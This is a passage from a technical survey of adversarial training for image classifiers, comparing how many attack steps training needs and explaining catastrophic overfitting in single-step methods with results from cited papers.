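Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) extend the range to forty steps in *TAET*. They trained a ResNet-18 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have many more images than others. Their method trains on clean images for 40 epochs and then on attacked images for another 60, with a loss that gives extra weight to the hardest classes. The accuracies in the table appear to be averages over classes, since the ten-step row is close to the group's class-balanced results elsewhere.

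| Attack steps (K) | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 78.86% | 22.70% | 19.77% |
| 10 | 85 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% |
| 20 | about 147 (estimated) | 73.27% | 36.62% | 31.36% |
| 30 | 208 | 73.24% | 37.55% | 33.17% |
| 40 | 270 | 73.89% | 36.43% | 32.20% |

The timings fall on a straight line of about 6.2 seconds per attack step plus a fixed 23 seconds, and the twenty-step estimate is based on that line. Because of the fixed time, thirty steps take 2.4 times as long as ten, somewhat less than the factor of 2.8 expected from K + 1. The group also estimates that one attack step takes 62% as long as an ordinary training update, close to the two thirds found by counting operations.

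Fixed work, such as loading images, can make the relative slowdown from an attack much smaller than K + 1. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds for an epoch of standard training and 123.85 seconds for an epoch with 20-step PGD. That is 6.4 times as long, compared with the 21 times K + 1 predicts. Each attack step added 5.2 seconds, just over a quarter of a standard epoch. If the timings are right, fixed work probably took more than half of the standard epoch. The time added by an extra step, relative to standard training, can therefore differ several-fold between machines and implementations.

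The long-tailed robustness results agree with Gowal and colleagues' finding that little is left to gain after ten steps. Going from ten to thirty steps adds 2.0 points under AutoAttack and takes 2.4 times as long, while going from ten to forty adds 1.0 points and takes 3.2 times as long. The figures rise by 0.2 points, then rise by 1.8, then fall by 1.0, which looks like noise of about a point around a shallow upward trend. Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend ten steps as a compromise. They test the weights from the final epoch without early stopping, so late overfitting could affect some results more than others.

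The five-step row is harder to interpret because the step size is uncertain. The appendix gives it as 2/255, and the attack starts almost exactly at the original image, so five steps could move a pixel by 10/255 and reach the edge of the budget. But in a separate comparison of step sizes, the row for 1/255 contains the same five accuracies as the ten-step row above. If the step-count experiment actually used 1/255, five steps could move a pixel by at most 5/255, less than two thirds of the budget. That would explain why the five-step network has the highest clean accuracy and by far the lowest robust accuracy. The 11.4-point gain from five steps to ten would then come mainly from letting the attack move pixels farther.

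That comparison of step sizes has another probable error. At α = 3/255 it gives 37.74% accuracy under AutoAttack and 36.20% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. In every other row of both tables, AutoAttack accuracy is between 2.9 and 5.3 points below PGD accuracy, so an AutoAttack figure near 32% would fit. The group's conclusion that larger steps raise AutoAttack accuracy by more than six points depends entirely on the 37.74% figure.

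### How the budget changes the comparison

A Euclidean budget limits the perturbation's length to ε, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Each attack step moves the perturbation a fixed distance along the gradient, then scales it back to length ε if it is longer. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) compared one step with seven under this kind of budget in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad animal categories, with ε = 3.

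On CIFAR-10, with two graphics processors, training took 1.2 hours without an attack, 2.9 hours with one step and 9.1 hours with seven. The group then attacked the trained networks with 20 steps from each of ten starts, at a range of perturbation budgets. The one-step networks were more accurate than the seven-step networks against small perturbations but less accurate against large ones.

A calculation suggests why. Suppose the direction of the gradient stays constant throughout the attack. In 3,072 dimensions, a random starting perturbation almost always has a length very close to ε and lies almost at right angles to the gradient. The group's single step moves it 1.5ε along the gradient. After rescaling, the part of the perturbation that points along the gradient has length

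$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1+1.5^2}}\,\varepsilon \approx 0.83\,\varepsilon$$

The rest of the perturbation comes from the random start and does not raise the loss. The seven-step attack uses steps of about 0.36ε and rescales after each one, which brings the part that raises the loss to 0.98ε. So even where the loss is perfectly linear, one step raises it only about 85% as much as seven steps do. Training with one step then resembles training with a smaller perturbation budget, which would improve accuracy against small perturbations but reduce it against large ones.

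The evidence for Restricted ImageNet is weaker. Goodwin and colleagues tested each network at its best epoch. With eight GPUs, the best seven-step weights came 2.6 hours into a 38.8-hour run, around epoch 10 and long before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50. The best one-step weights came 10.9 hours into a 12.9-hour run. The seven-step network may therefore have been far from fully trained.

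If a weak attack acts like a smaller budget, training with a larger budget may provide some of the benefit of more steps. Gowal and colleagues trained with ten steps at ε = 9.6/255 and tested at 8/255 as before. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, twice the gain from six additional steps, with no extra passes. With extra data, the gain was only 0.36 points, slightly less than the gain from six more steps. The experiment did not vary the number of steps, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget would help a two-step attack as much.

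On ImageNet, papers from 2025 and 2026 use far fewer steps than CIFAR-10 papers do, usually with a smaller budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four networks trained against three-step PGD at ε = 4/255, the largest for 300 epochs. One of the four, a ConvNeXt-L with 197.8 million weights, has 78.8% clean accuracy, 61.7% accuracy under PGD-100 and 60.1% under AutoAttack. The last two figures are close, which gives no sign of gradient masking, the main danger of training with a short attack. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) also uses three steps, each of size 2ε/3, for ImageNet networks with Euclidean budgets. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* trains on ImageNet with two steps for 50 epochs, and chose the short attack for stability as well as to save computation. These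 results show that three steps are enough to train a strong ImageNet classifier at 4/255, but not how much a fourth step would add.

### Better steps instead of more steps

An attack can also become stronger without taking more steps. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, added a term to the loss that the attack maximizes. The term is proportional to the squared difference between the network's predicted probabilities on the perturbed and clean images. Its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already shifted most, so the attack continues in a direction that has begun to work, much as it would with momentum.

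They used the guided attack in single-step training and in ten-step TRADES, and tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack. The single-step baseline in the table is the method of Wong and colleagues.

| Network | Attack steps | Training attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | Ordinary | 82.83% | 43.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | Guided | 80.49% | 47.30% |
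| ResNet-18 | 10 | Ordinary (TRADES) | 81.73% | 48.75% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | Guided (TRADES) | 81.32% | 49.62% |
| WRN-34-10 | 1 | Ordinary | 82.05% | 43.14% |
| WRN-34-10 | 1 | Guided | 85.17% | 50.27% |
| WRN-34-10 | 10 | Ordinary (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.18% |
| WRN-34-10 | 10 | Guided (TRADES) | 83.58% | 53.32% |

With one step, guidance raised robust accuracy by 4.2 points on the smaller network and 7.1 on the larger one. With ten steps, the gains were 0.9 and 0.1 points. The ordinary TRADES run on the larger network used a budget about 1% smaller than 8/255, so the 0.1-point gain may be slightly understated. The 0.9-point gain came from using guided attacks in every other update; using them in every update brought only a marginal gain.

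The single-step gain comes only partly from the attack, because the group's single-step method also changes the training loss. It penalises differences between the predictions on the clean and attacked images, which smooths the network's response around each image and makes one gradient step more accurate. A better attack alone would therefore improve single-step training by less than the experiment suggests. The ten-step results are better evidence of the effect of a stronger attack, which made little difference on either network.

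Sriramanan and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that attack strength limits single-step training, whereas the amount of training data limits multi-step training. Gowal and colleagues' results support only part of this. At ten steps, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points, about fifteen times as much as six more attack steps did. Two-step training with the extra images reached 53.93%, ahead of sixteen-step training without them, and needed only about a third as much computation even though it processed twice as many images. But the extra images helped at every step count, by 6.2 to 8.3 points, and helped most with a single step. So the amount of data limits training with short attacks at least as much as training with long ones, and ten-step training differs in that its attack is already strong enough.

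Single-step training can depend even more on attack quality with other data. *SORA* (2026) tests a single-step method that adapts its step size during training. The tests use PathMNIST, a medical image dataset where catastrophic overfitting occurs more readily than on CIFAR-10. The full method reached 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10. Removing its rule for choosing the step size lowered this to 17.23%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.69% to 89.93%. Keeping the rule but limiting the step size gave 34.08% under PGD-10. PGD-10 is a weak test, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower, but the 28-point drop from removing the rule is much larger than any difference Gowal and colleagues found between two steps and sixteen.

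A loss that works well in a test attack can be a poor choice for training. Gowal and colleagues replaced the usual loss in their ten-step training attack with the margin loss, which measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the correct one. Researchers often prefer this loss for evaluation because it tends to produce stronger attacks. The resulting network had 54.72% accuracy under a 40-step attack with the margin loss, slightly more than the 53.87% of the network trained with the usual loss. Under the full test, however, it had only 48.79%, against 50.80% for the other network. The group attributes the discrepancy to gradient masking. With the number of steps held at ten, switching to the margin loss therefore lowered robust accuracy by about four times as much as six additional steps raised it.

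## Why is a rough attack often good enough?

An imperfect perturbation can still give a useful direction for updating the weights. Researchers have proved limits on how far an imperfect attack can distort the weight gradient, but the proofs rely on assumptions that deep networks violate. The explanation also draws on measurements, which show that the loss becomes close to linear inside the perturbation budget when training uses enough attack steps.

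### The gradient at the exact maximum

Let f(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image, the largest value that L(θ, x + δ, y) takes within the budget. When the weights change, the worst perturbation δ* usually shifts too, so the gradient of f might seem to need an extra term for that shift. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, proves that it does not. If L has a continuous weight gradient and only one perturbation attains the maximum, then

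$$\nabla f(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

The weight update can hold the perturbation δ* fixed because the gradient term that comes from δ* shifting with the weights vanishes. At a peak inside the budget, the loss is flat, so a small shift in δ* barely changes it. If the loss is still rising where a pixel meets the edge of the budget, a small change in the weights leaves that pixel at the edge.

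Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by δ, up to ε = 2, and the loss is L = θδ − δ²/2 with weight θ = 1. The loss peaks at 0.5 when δ = 1. Its gradient with respect to θ is δ, so the gradient at the peak is 1. An attack that stops at δ = 0.9 reaches a loss of 0.495, which is 1% too low, and a gradient of 0.9, which is 10% too small. The update still moves θ in the right direction, but two attacks that reach almost the same loss can give noticeably different weight updates.

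PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the error can matter. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the weight gradient is zero at a point that is not the true inner maximum, so training stalls even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

### How far off can an inexact attack be?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close an attack has come to a peak. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), is the further rise in loss that the current gradient predicts from moving to the best point in the budget. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x + δ, then

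$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

The second form follows because the best δ′ moves every pixel to the edge of the budget in the direction of its gradient's sign, which makes δ′·g equal to ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Written pixel by pixel, the condition is

$$c(\delta)=\sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon-\delta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$$

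No term can be negative, since no pixel moves by more than ε. The sum, c, is zero only if each pixel either has a zero gradient or is already at the edge its gradient points towards. Suppose ε = 8 and a pixel's gradient is +0.01 per unit. The pixel adds nothing to c if it has moved by +8, 0.02 if it has moved by +6, and 0.16 if it has moved by −8.

A value of zero does not prove that the attack has found the worst perturbation. The value is also zero at a minimum inside the budget, where the gradient vanishes, and at a local maximum that is lower than the highest one. Because c scales with the gradient, a network with very small gradients can produce low values even when harmful perturbations exist.

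Wang, Ma and colleagues used this measure to bound the effect of inexact attacks on training. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- The loss gradients change smoothly as the weights and the image change.
- Within the budget, the loss is strongly concave in the image: in every direction it curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature μ.
- The noise from training on random batches has a variance of at most σ².

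If every attack ends with c no greater than τ, strong concavity implies that the perturbation is within √(τ/μ) of the true maximum. If the weight gradient also changes by at most B per unit change in the image, its error is at most B√(τ/μ). In the one-pixel example, c = 0.1 × (2 − 0.9) = 0.11 and both μ and B equal 1. Setting τ = c gives a bound of 0.33, while the actual error is 0.1.

With a suitable learning rate and enough weight updates T, the gradient of the average worst-case training loss F satisfies

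$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2B^2\tau}{\mu}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and β limits how quickly the gradient of F can change. The term with σ comes from batch noise and shrinks as training goes on, whichever attack is used. The term with τ is a floor that only a better attack can lower. Once that floor is small compared with the noise term, more attack steps can improve the guarantee very little, which fits the diminishing returns from extra steps. But the bound is only an upper limit on a quantity tied to the training loss, so we cannot use it to predict robust accuracy on test images.

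Strong concavity is the least realistic of the assumptions, because it allows only one peak within the budget and excludes a loss that is linear in the image. As the loss becomes less curved, μ approaches zero and the bound grows without limit for any fixed τ. The bound is therefore of little use for nearly linear losses, for which short attacks should work best.

The group's measurements do not depend on these assumptions. It trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD-10, attacked the test images, and sorted the results into 20 bins by their values of c, from 0 to 0.1. As c decreased, accuracy fell and loss rose, both roughly linearly. The group also trained with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found very similar robustness and similar distributions of c throughout. Twelve such steps can cross the whole budget from any starting point, so the extra steps barely extended how far the attack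 could move.

An accurate attack may matter least early in training, when the weights are still changing fast. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, found that a finished network classified adversarial images made against its early weights about as accurately as clean images. This result motivates schedules with fewer attack steps at the start.

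### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues took the tight clustering of losses across their 100,000 random starts as evidence that PGD comes close to the best any gradient-based attack can do. This is a conjecture, since every start could have missed a narrow, higher peak. If it is right, training does not need to find one particular perturbation, because almost any start leads to one that is nearly as bad.

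*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that attacks from different starts find perturbations that are well apart but have similar losses, all far above the clean loss. These near-ties raise a problem with Danskin's theorem, which gives a single gradient only when the worst perturbation is unique. When several perturbations tie, the worst-case loss changes in any given direction at the largest of the rates for the individual perturbations.

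Mądry and colleagues concluded that the weight gradient at any one of the worst perturbations, unless it is zero, gives a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. When several perturbations tie for the worst, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at another.

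The version in Cevher's slides has one weight θ and the loss θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every perturbation gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes θ negative and raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. But θ = 0 already minimizes the worst-case loss, so no update could have lowered it.

With two weights, the same thing can happen at a point where the worst-case loss can still be reduced. Suppose two perturbations give the losses θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, so the worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. The perturbations tie at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where the first gives the gradient (1, 2). An update using that gradient with learning rate η moves the weights to (−η, −2η) and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 3η. An update using the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would have lowered it by η.

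Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, generalises this averaging. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as finding the best weighted combination of the weight gradients from several adversarial examples. Attacking each image M times, with K steps each time, takes about M(K + 1) passes per update, including M passes for the weight gradients.

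For a smooth loss, the failure at every learning rate requires an exact tie between worst perturbations. Such ties rarely matter because the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient at almost every setting of the weights, and wherever it does, all the worst perturbations give that same gradient. Near-ties can still cause trouble because real learning rates are not infinitely small. If θ₂ starts at 0.01 in the two-weight example, any learning rate above about 0.013 raises the loss. But the next update can reverse the increase. After the update from (0, 0), the other perturbation is the worst, and its gradient takes the weights to (−2η, 0), where the loss is −2η, lower than before the two updates.

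Experiments also suggest that the objection matters more in theory than in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method was more stable than PGD and raised robustness faster early in training. But PGD still performed better on networks with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and batch normalisation (which rescales activations using batch statistics), two very common components. They say current theory cannot explain this. A longer attack would not resolve the objection, because the tied perturbations in the counterexamples are already exact maxima.

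### When the loss is nearly linear

FGSM is exact only for a linear loss. For a loss that is roughly linear within the budget, let γ be the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

FGSM chooses the corner where the linear approximation of the loss is highest. The approximation is off by at most γ, so the true maximum is at most γ above that value and the loss at the corner is at most γ below it. One step of size ε from the original image therefore comes within 2γ of the worst case, and further steps can add at most 2γ to the loss. This guarantee is useful only when γ is small.

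FOSC is linked to linearity. If the attack is long enough and no gradient sign changes during it, every pixel ends at the edge its gradient points towards, so the FOSC value c is 0. A positive c after a long enough attack therefore means that at least one gradient sign changed. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) makes this argument for an input with a single value.

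Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how γ depends on the number of attack steps used in training. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps at ε = 8/255, and estimated γ on the training images throughout training with a separate 50-step search. They measured robust accuracy with the MultiTargeted attack.

| Attack steps (K) | Passes per update | Typical γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
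|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | around 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 3 | around 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 5 | around 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 9 | around 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 17 | around 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

With γ around 0.1, one step comes within about 0.2 of the worst-case loss, so a longer attack can raise the loss only slightly more. For comparison, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. With γ around 10, the guarantee is useless. The change between these two cases happens between two and four steps. Going from four steps to sixteen takes 3.4 times as much computation and adds 0.23 points, which is less than the sampling error of the test set.

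Gowal and colleagues later used the same architecture and budget but found a 3.4-point gain from four to sixteen steps, and 47.75% robust accuracy at two steps instead of zero. Step size may explain much of this difference. In their other CIFAR-10 runs, Qin and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is more than three times the budget. They also replaced signed steps with Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by its recent gradients and whose first step moves almost every pixel by the full step size. If the runs in the table used the same setting, every attack could cross the budget in one step, so extra steps did not let it move any farther, whereas under Gowal and colleagues' rule they did. The oversized steps may also have contributed to the collapse at one and two steps, since Wong and colleagues found that large single steps can trigger catastrophic overfitting.

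These runs alone cannot show whether linearity makes short attacks sufficient or is just a side effect of stronger training. Qin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for nonlinearity to the training loss:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma+\mu'\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

Here δ<sub>LLR</sub> is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is most wrong, and λ and μ′ set the strength of the two penalties. LLR stands for local linearity regulariser, the name of the method. The attack takes a few gradient steps towards the largest deviation from linearity, rather than the highest loss, and the weight update then reduces that deviation. The λ term flattens the curvature of the loss, and the μ′ term limits how much the loss can rise even when it is linear. Qin and colleagues proved that the two quantities together bound the change in loss, which is at most |δ·∇<sub>x</sub>L(x)|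 + γ for every perturbation in the budget.

They then trained a slightly narrower network, WRN-28-8, with one or two steps, using only the λ penalty.

| Training method | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

With two steps, the penalty raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.50%. The network's values of γ on test images were similar to those of a network trained adversarially with 20 steps. The gain in accuracy is the best evidence that linearity helps short attacks succeed, because only the training objective changed. One step was still too few, probably because it could not find the nonlinearity that the penalty was meant to remove.

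The penalty saved more computation on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with both penalties and two steps reached 72.70% clean and 47.00% robust accuracy, compared with 69.20% and 39.70% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU v3 cores, making it about five times as fast. Counting K + 1 passes per update would suggest a tenfold speedup, but LLR needs extra passes to compute the clean image's gradient and differentiate through it. These bring the total to roughly six passes per update and explain most of the difference. The robust accuracies come from only 1,000 test images, but the 7.3-point gap is several times the sampling error.

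The loss is harder to keep nearly linear as the perturbation budget grows. At ε = 16/255 on ImageNet, LLR needed ten steps and reached 6.1% robust accuracy, against 6.3% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and its clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, four or more ordinary attack steps produced a nearly linear loss, but the number of steps needed may differ for other budgets, data sets or step sizes.

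### How many steps do trained networks resist?

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed each step of a 20-step attack on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of greyscale clothing images. One network had standard training, and the other two trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, with 20 attack steps and budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. The main results use a budget of 0.1.

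| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 | When the attack succeeded (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Mostly at the first step |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | Spread over many steps |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | Many images survived all 20 steps |

On all three networks, the average loss stopped rising before the twentieth step. Eight steps of ε/4 are enough to cross the budget from any start, so the later steps weren't needed to cover more distance. The accuracies in the table come from a stronger test with three random starts. Even in that test, about 85% of the images that the ε = 0.1 network classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack at ε = 0.1, as were 89% for the ε = 0.2 network. Adding steps can change the prediction only for the remaining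 images, and many of those are already misclassified in the early steps.

Durgule argues that loss curves reveal little about robustness, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the attack (0.388 and 0.440) but a 60-point gap in robust accuracy. However, the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, while the 60-point gap is at a budget of 0.2.

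The gradient measurements are a better challenge to the linear account. Durgule compared the directions of successive gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The more robust network's loss gradient therefore turned more sharply at the start of the attack, which suggests that a network can be robust without a nearly linear loss. The study covers one small architecture and one simple data set, and its budgets are far larger than 8/255, so the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks may behave differently.

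## What goes wrong with one or two steps?

Training with a single attack step takes only two passes per update, but for years most researchers dismissed it because networks trained with plain FGSM resisted FGSM but failed against attacks that took several smaller steps. Wong and colleagues revived the approach in 2020 by changing where the step starts and how long it is. They also named its failure mode, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within an epoch or two while accuracy against the single-step training attack stays high.

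### Start and step size

Wong and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps from each of ten random starts. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Start of the single step | Step size α | Early stopping | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | No | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image | 8/255 | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% |
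| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | No | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | No | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | No | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | No | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random | 16/255 | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% |

A random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step added two more points. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, which was made for different images, also worked far better than starting from none. Doubling the step size to 16/255 made the collapse return. Stopping training just before the collapse preserved some robustness but left the network only partly trained, with clean accuracy near 71%.

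Wong and colleagues describe single-step training as equally effective as PGD training. Single-step training does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD-7 in 2017, but that network was trained with an older recipe. With the newer recipe and the same test attack, PGD-7 reached 50.69%, 4.6 points above the best single-step result.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017 without getting robust networks. They moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then took a gradient step of the same length, so each pixel's total change was −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues compared this method with starting at a random point anywhere in the budget and taking a full step, using ten runs of each on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Tramèr's method averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.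 The other method averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

Some MNIST networks are small enough for a solver to determine exactly which images they classify correctly under every perturbation in the budget. At ε = 0.1, this method proved 96.8% robust accuracy for the single-step network and 96.7% for one trained with 40 steps. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy problem.

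### How the collapse happens

Suppose ε = 8, in units of 1/255, and the loss depends only on the change δ to one pixel. For δ between 0 and 8, let the loss be 0.1 + 0.1δ(8 − δ). It is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 1.7 at δ = 4, and falls back to 0.1 at δ = 8. FGSM computes a positive gradient at δ = 0 and takes a full step to δ = 8, where the loss is no higher than at the original image. An attack with steps of 2 reaches the peak at δ = 4.

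Catastrophic overfitting is the change from a nearly linear loss to one of this shape:

1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear within the budget. The single step lands near the worst point, and the weight update lowers the loss there.
2. Later, the weights reach values at which the loss rises away from the original image, peaks inside the budget and falls again before the edge.
3. The gradient at the start still points uphill, so the attack takes its full step and overshoots the peak.
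4. The loss at that point is already low, so the weight update has little reason to flatten the peak. Training continues on images that are, in effect, not adversarial.
5. A multi-step attack with shorter steps finds the peak, and the network misclassifies the image.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this change in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single step was almost as strong as the longer attack.

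They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within its perturbation budget. It equals 1 for a linear loss. The measured alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. An untrained ResNet-18 starts at about 0.85, which explains why FGSM works early in training.

On some images, the overshoot makes the attack lower the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these images abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. *SORA* tested a collapsed network with single steps of many lengths. Accuracy was high at some lengths, including 6/255, and dropped sharply at others, including 2/255, although a shorter step is normally easier to resist.

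Chao Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* suggests that training does not recover because the training loss barely changes in the direction that destroys robustness, which lets the weights drift that way. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of recent values, which was still robust, to the collapsed values. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. The measurements support this explanation for one network design on CIFAR-10, but the theory is informal.

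### Why noise helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. They reasoned that FGSM alone always changes each pixel by the full budget, so the network may learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 and pushing every pixel's final perturbation to the full budget. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD-10, so variety is unnecessary when the attack takes many steps.

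They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. After clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

For ε = 8 and α = 10, this is 7.1, while plain FGSM always moves a pixel by 8. It rises to 8 for α = 16, the setting that collapsed, because a step that long takes every pixel to the edge of the allowed range wherever it starts. Plain FGSM with its step shortened to 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start and a step of 10/255. Both figures come from runs with early stopping.

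However, size cannot be the whole explanation. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) made the perturbations larger and avoided the collapse. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to the image, takes a step of ε from there, and does not clip the total change to the budget. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change at ε = 8 is about 12, far more than FGSM's. Lengthening the step without adding noise still led to zero robust accuracy.

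De Jorge and colleagues found that when the noise is large, clipping cancels much of the gradient step and leaves a perturbation closer to pure noise. Without clipping, the network always trains on the full step. The loss surface looked about as smooth after training with N-FGSM as after training with an explicit smoothness penalty, which suggests that the noise itself smooths the loss.

### Budget, network and data

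The collapse becomes more likely as the budget grows. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start version had 0% robust accuracy. Raising only the training budget has the same effect. In tests at 8/255 by de Jorge and colleagues, the robust accuracy of random-start FGSM fell from 46.08% to 0.0% when they trained at 12/255 instead of 8/255.

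Two-step training can collapse too, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 runs with steps of ε/2 were stable and robust. In their experiments and those of de Jorge and colleagues, PGD-2 collapsed at larger budgets within the tested range, which ended at 16/255, while PGD-10 remained robust throughout. Qin and colleagues' two-step networks collapsed even at 8/255, perhaps because their steps were too long.

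Results on ImageNet are less consistent. Plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 in either group's experiments. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start FGSM collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM survived. De Jorge and colleagues saw the opposite, with robust accuracy of 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% for random-start FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance could explain the disagreement.

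The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at 10/255 with a single convolutional layer of four filters, the small weight patterns that the network slides across an image. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies small pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no comparable filter in deep networks.

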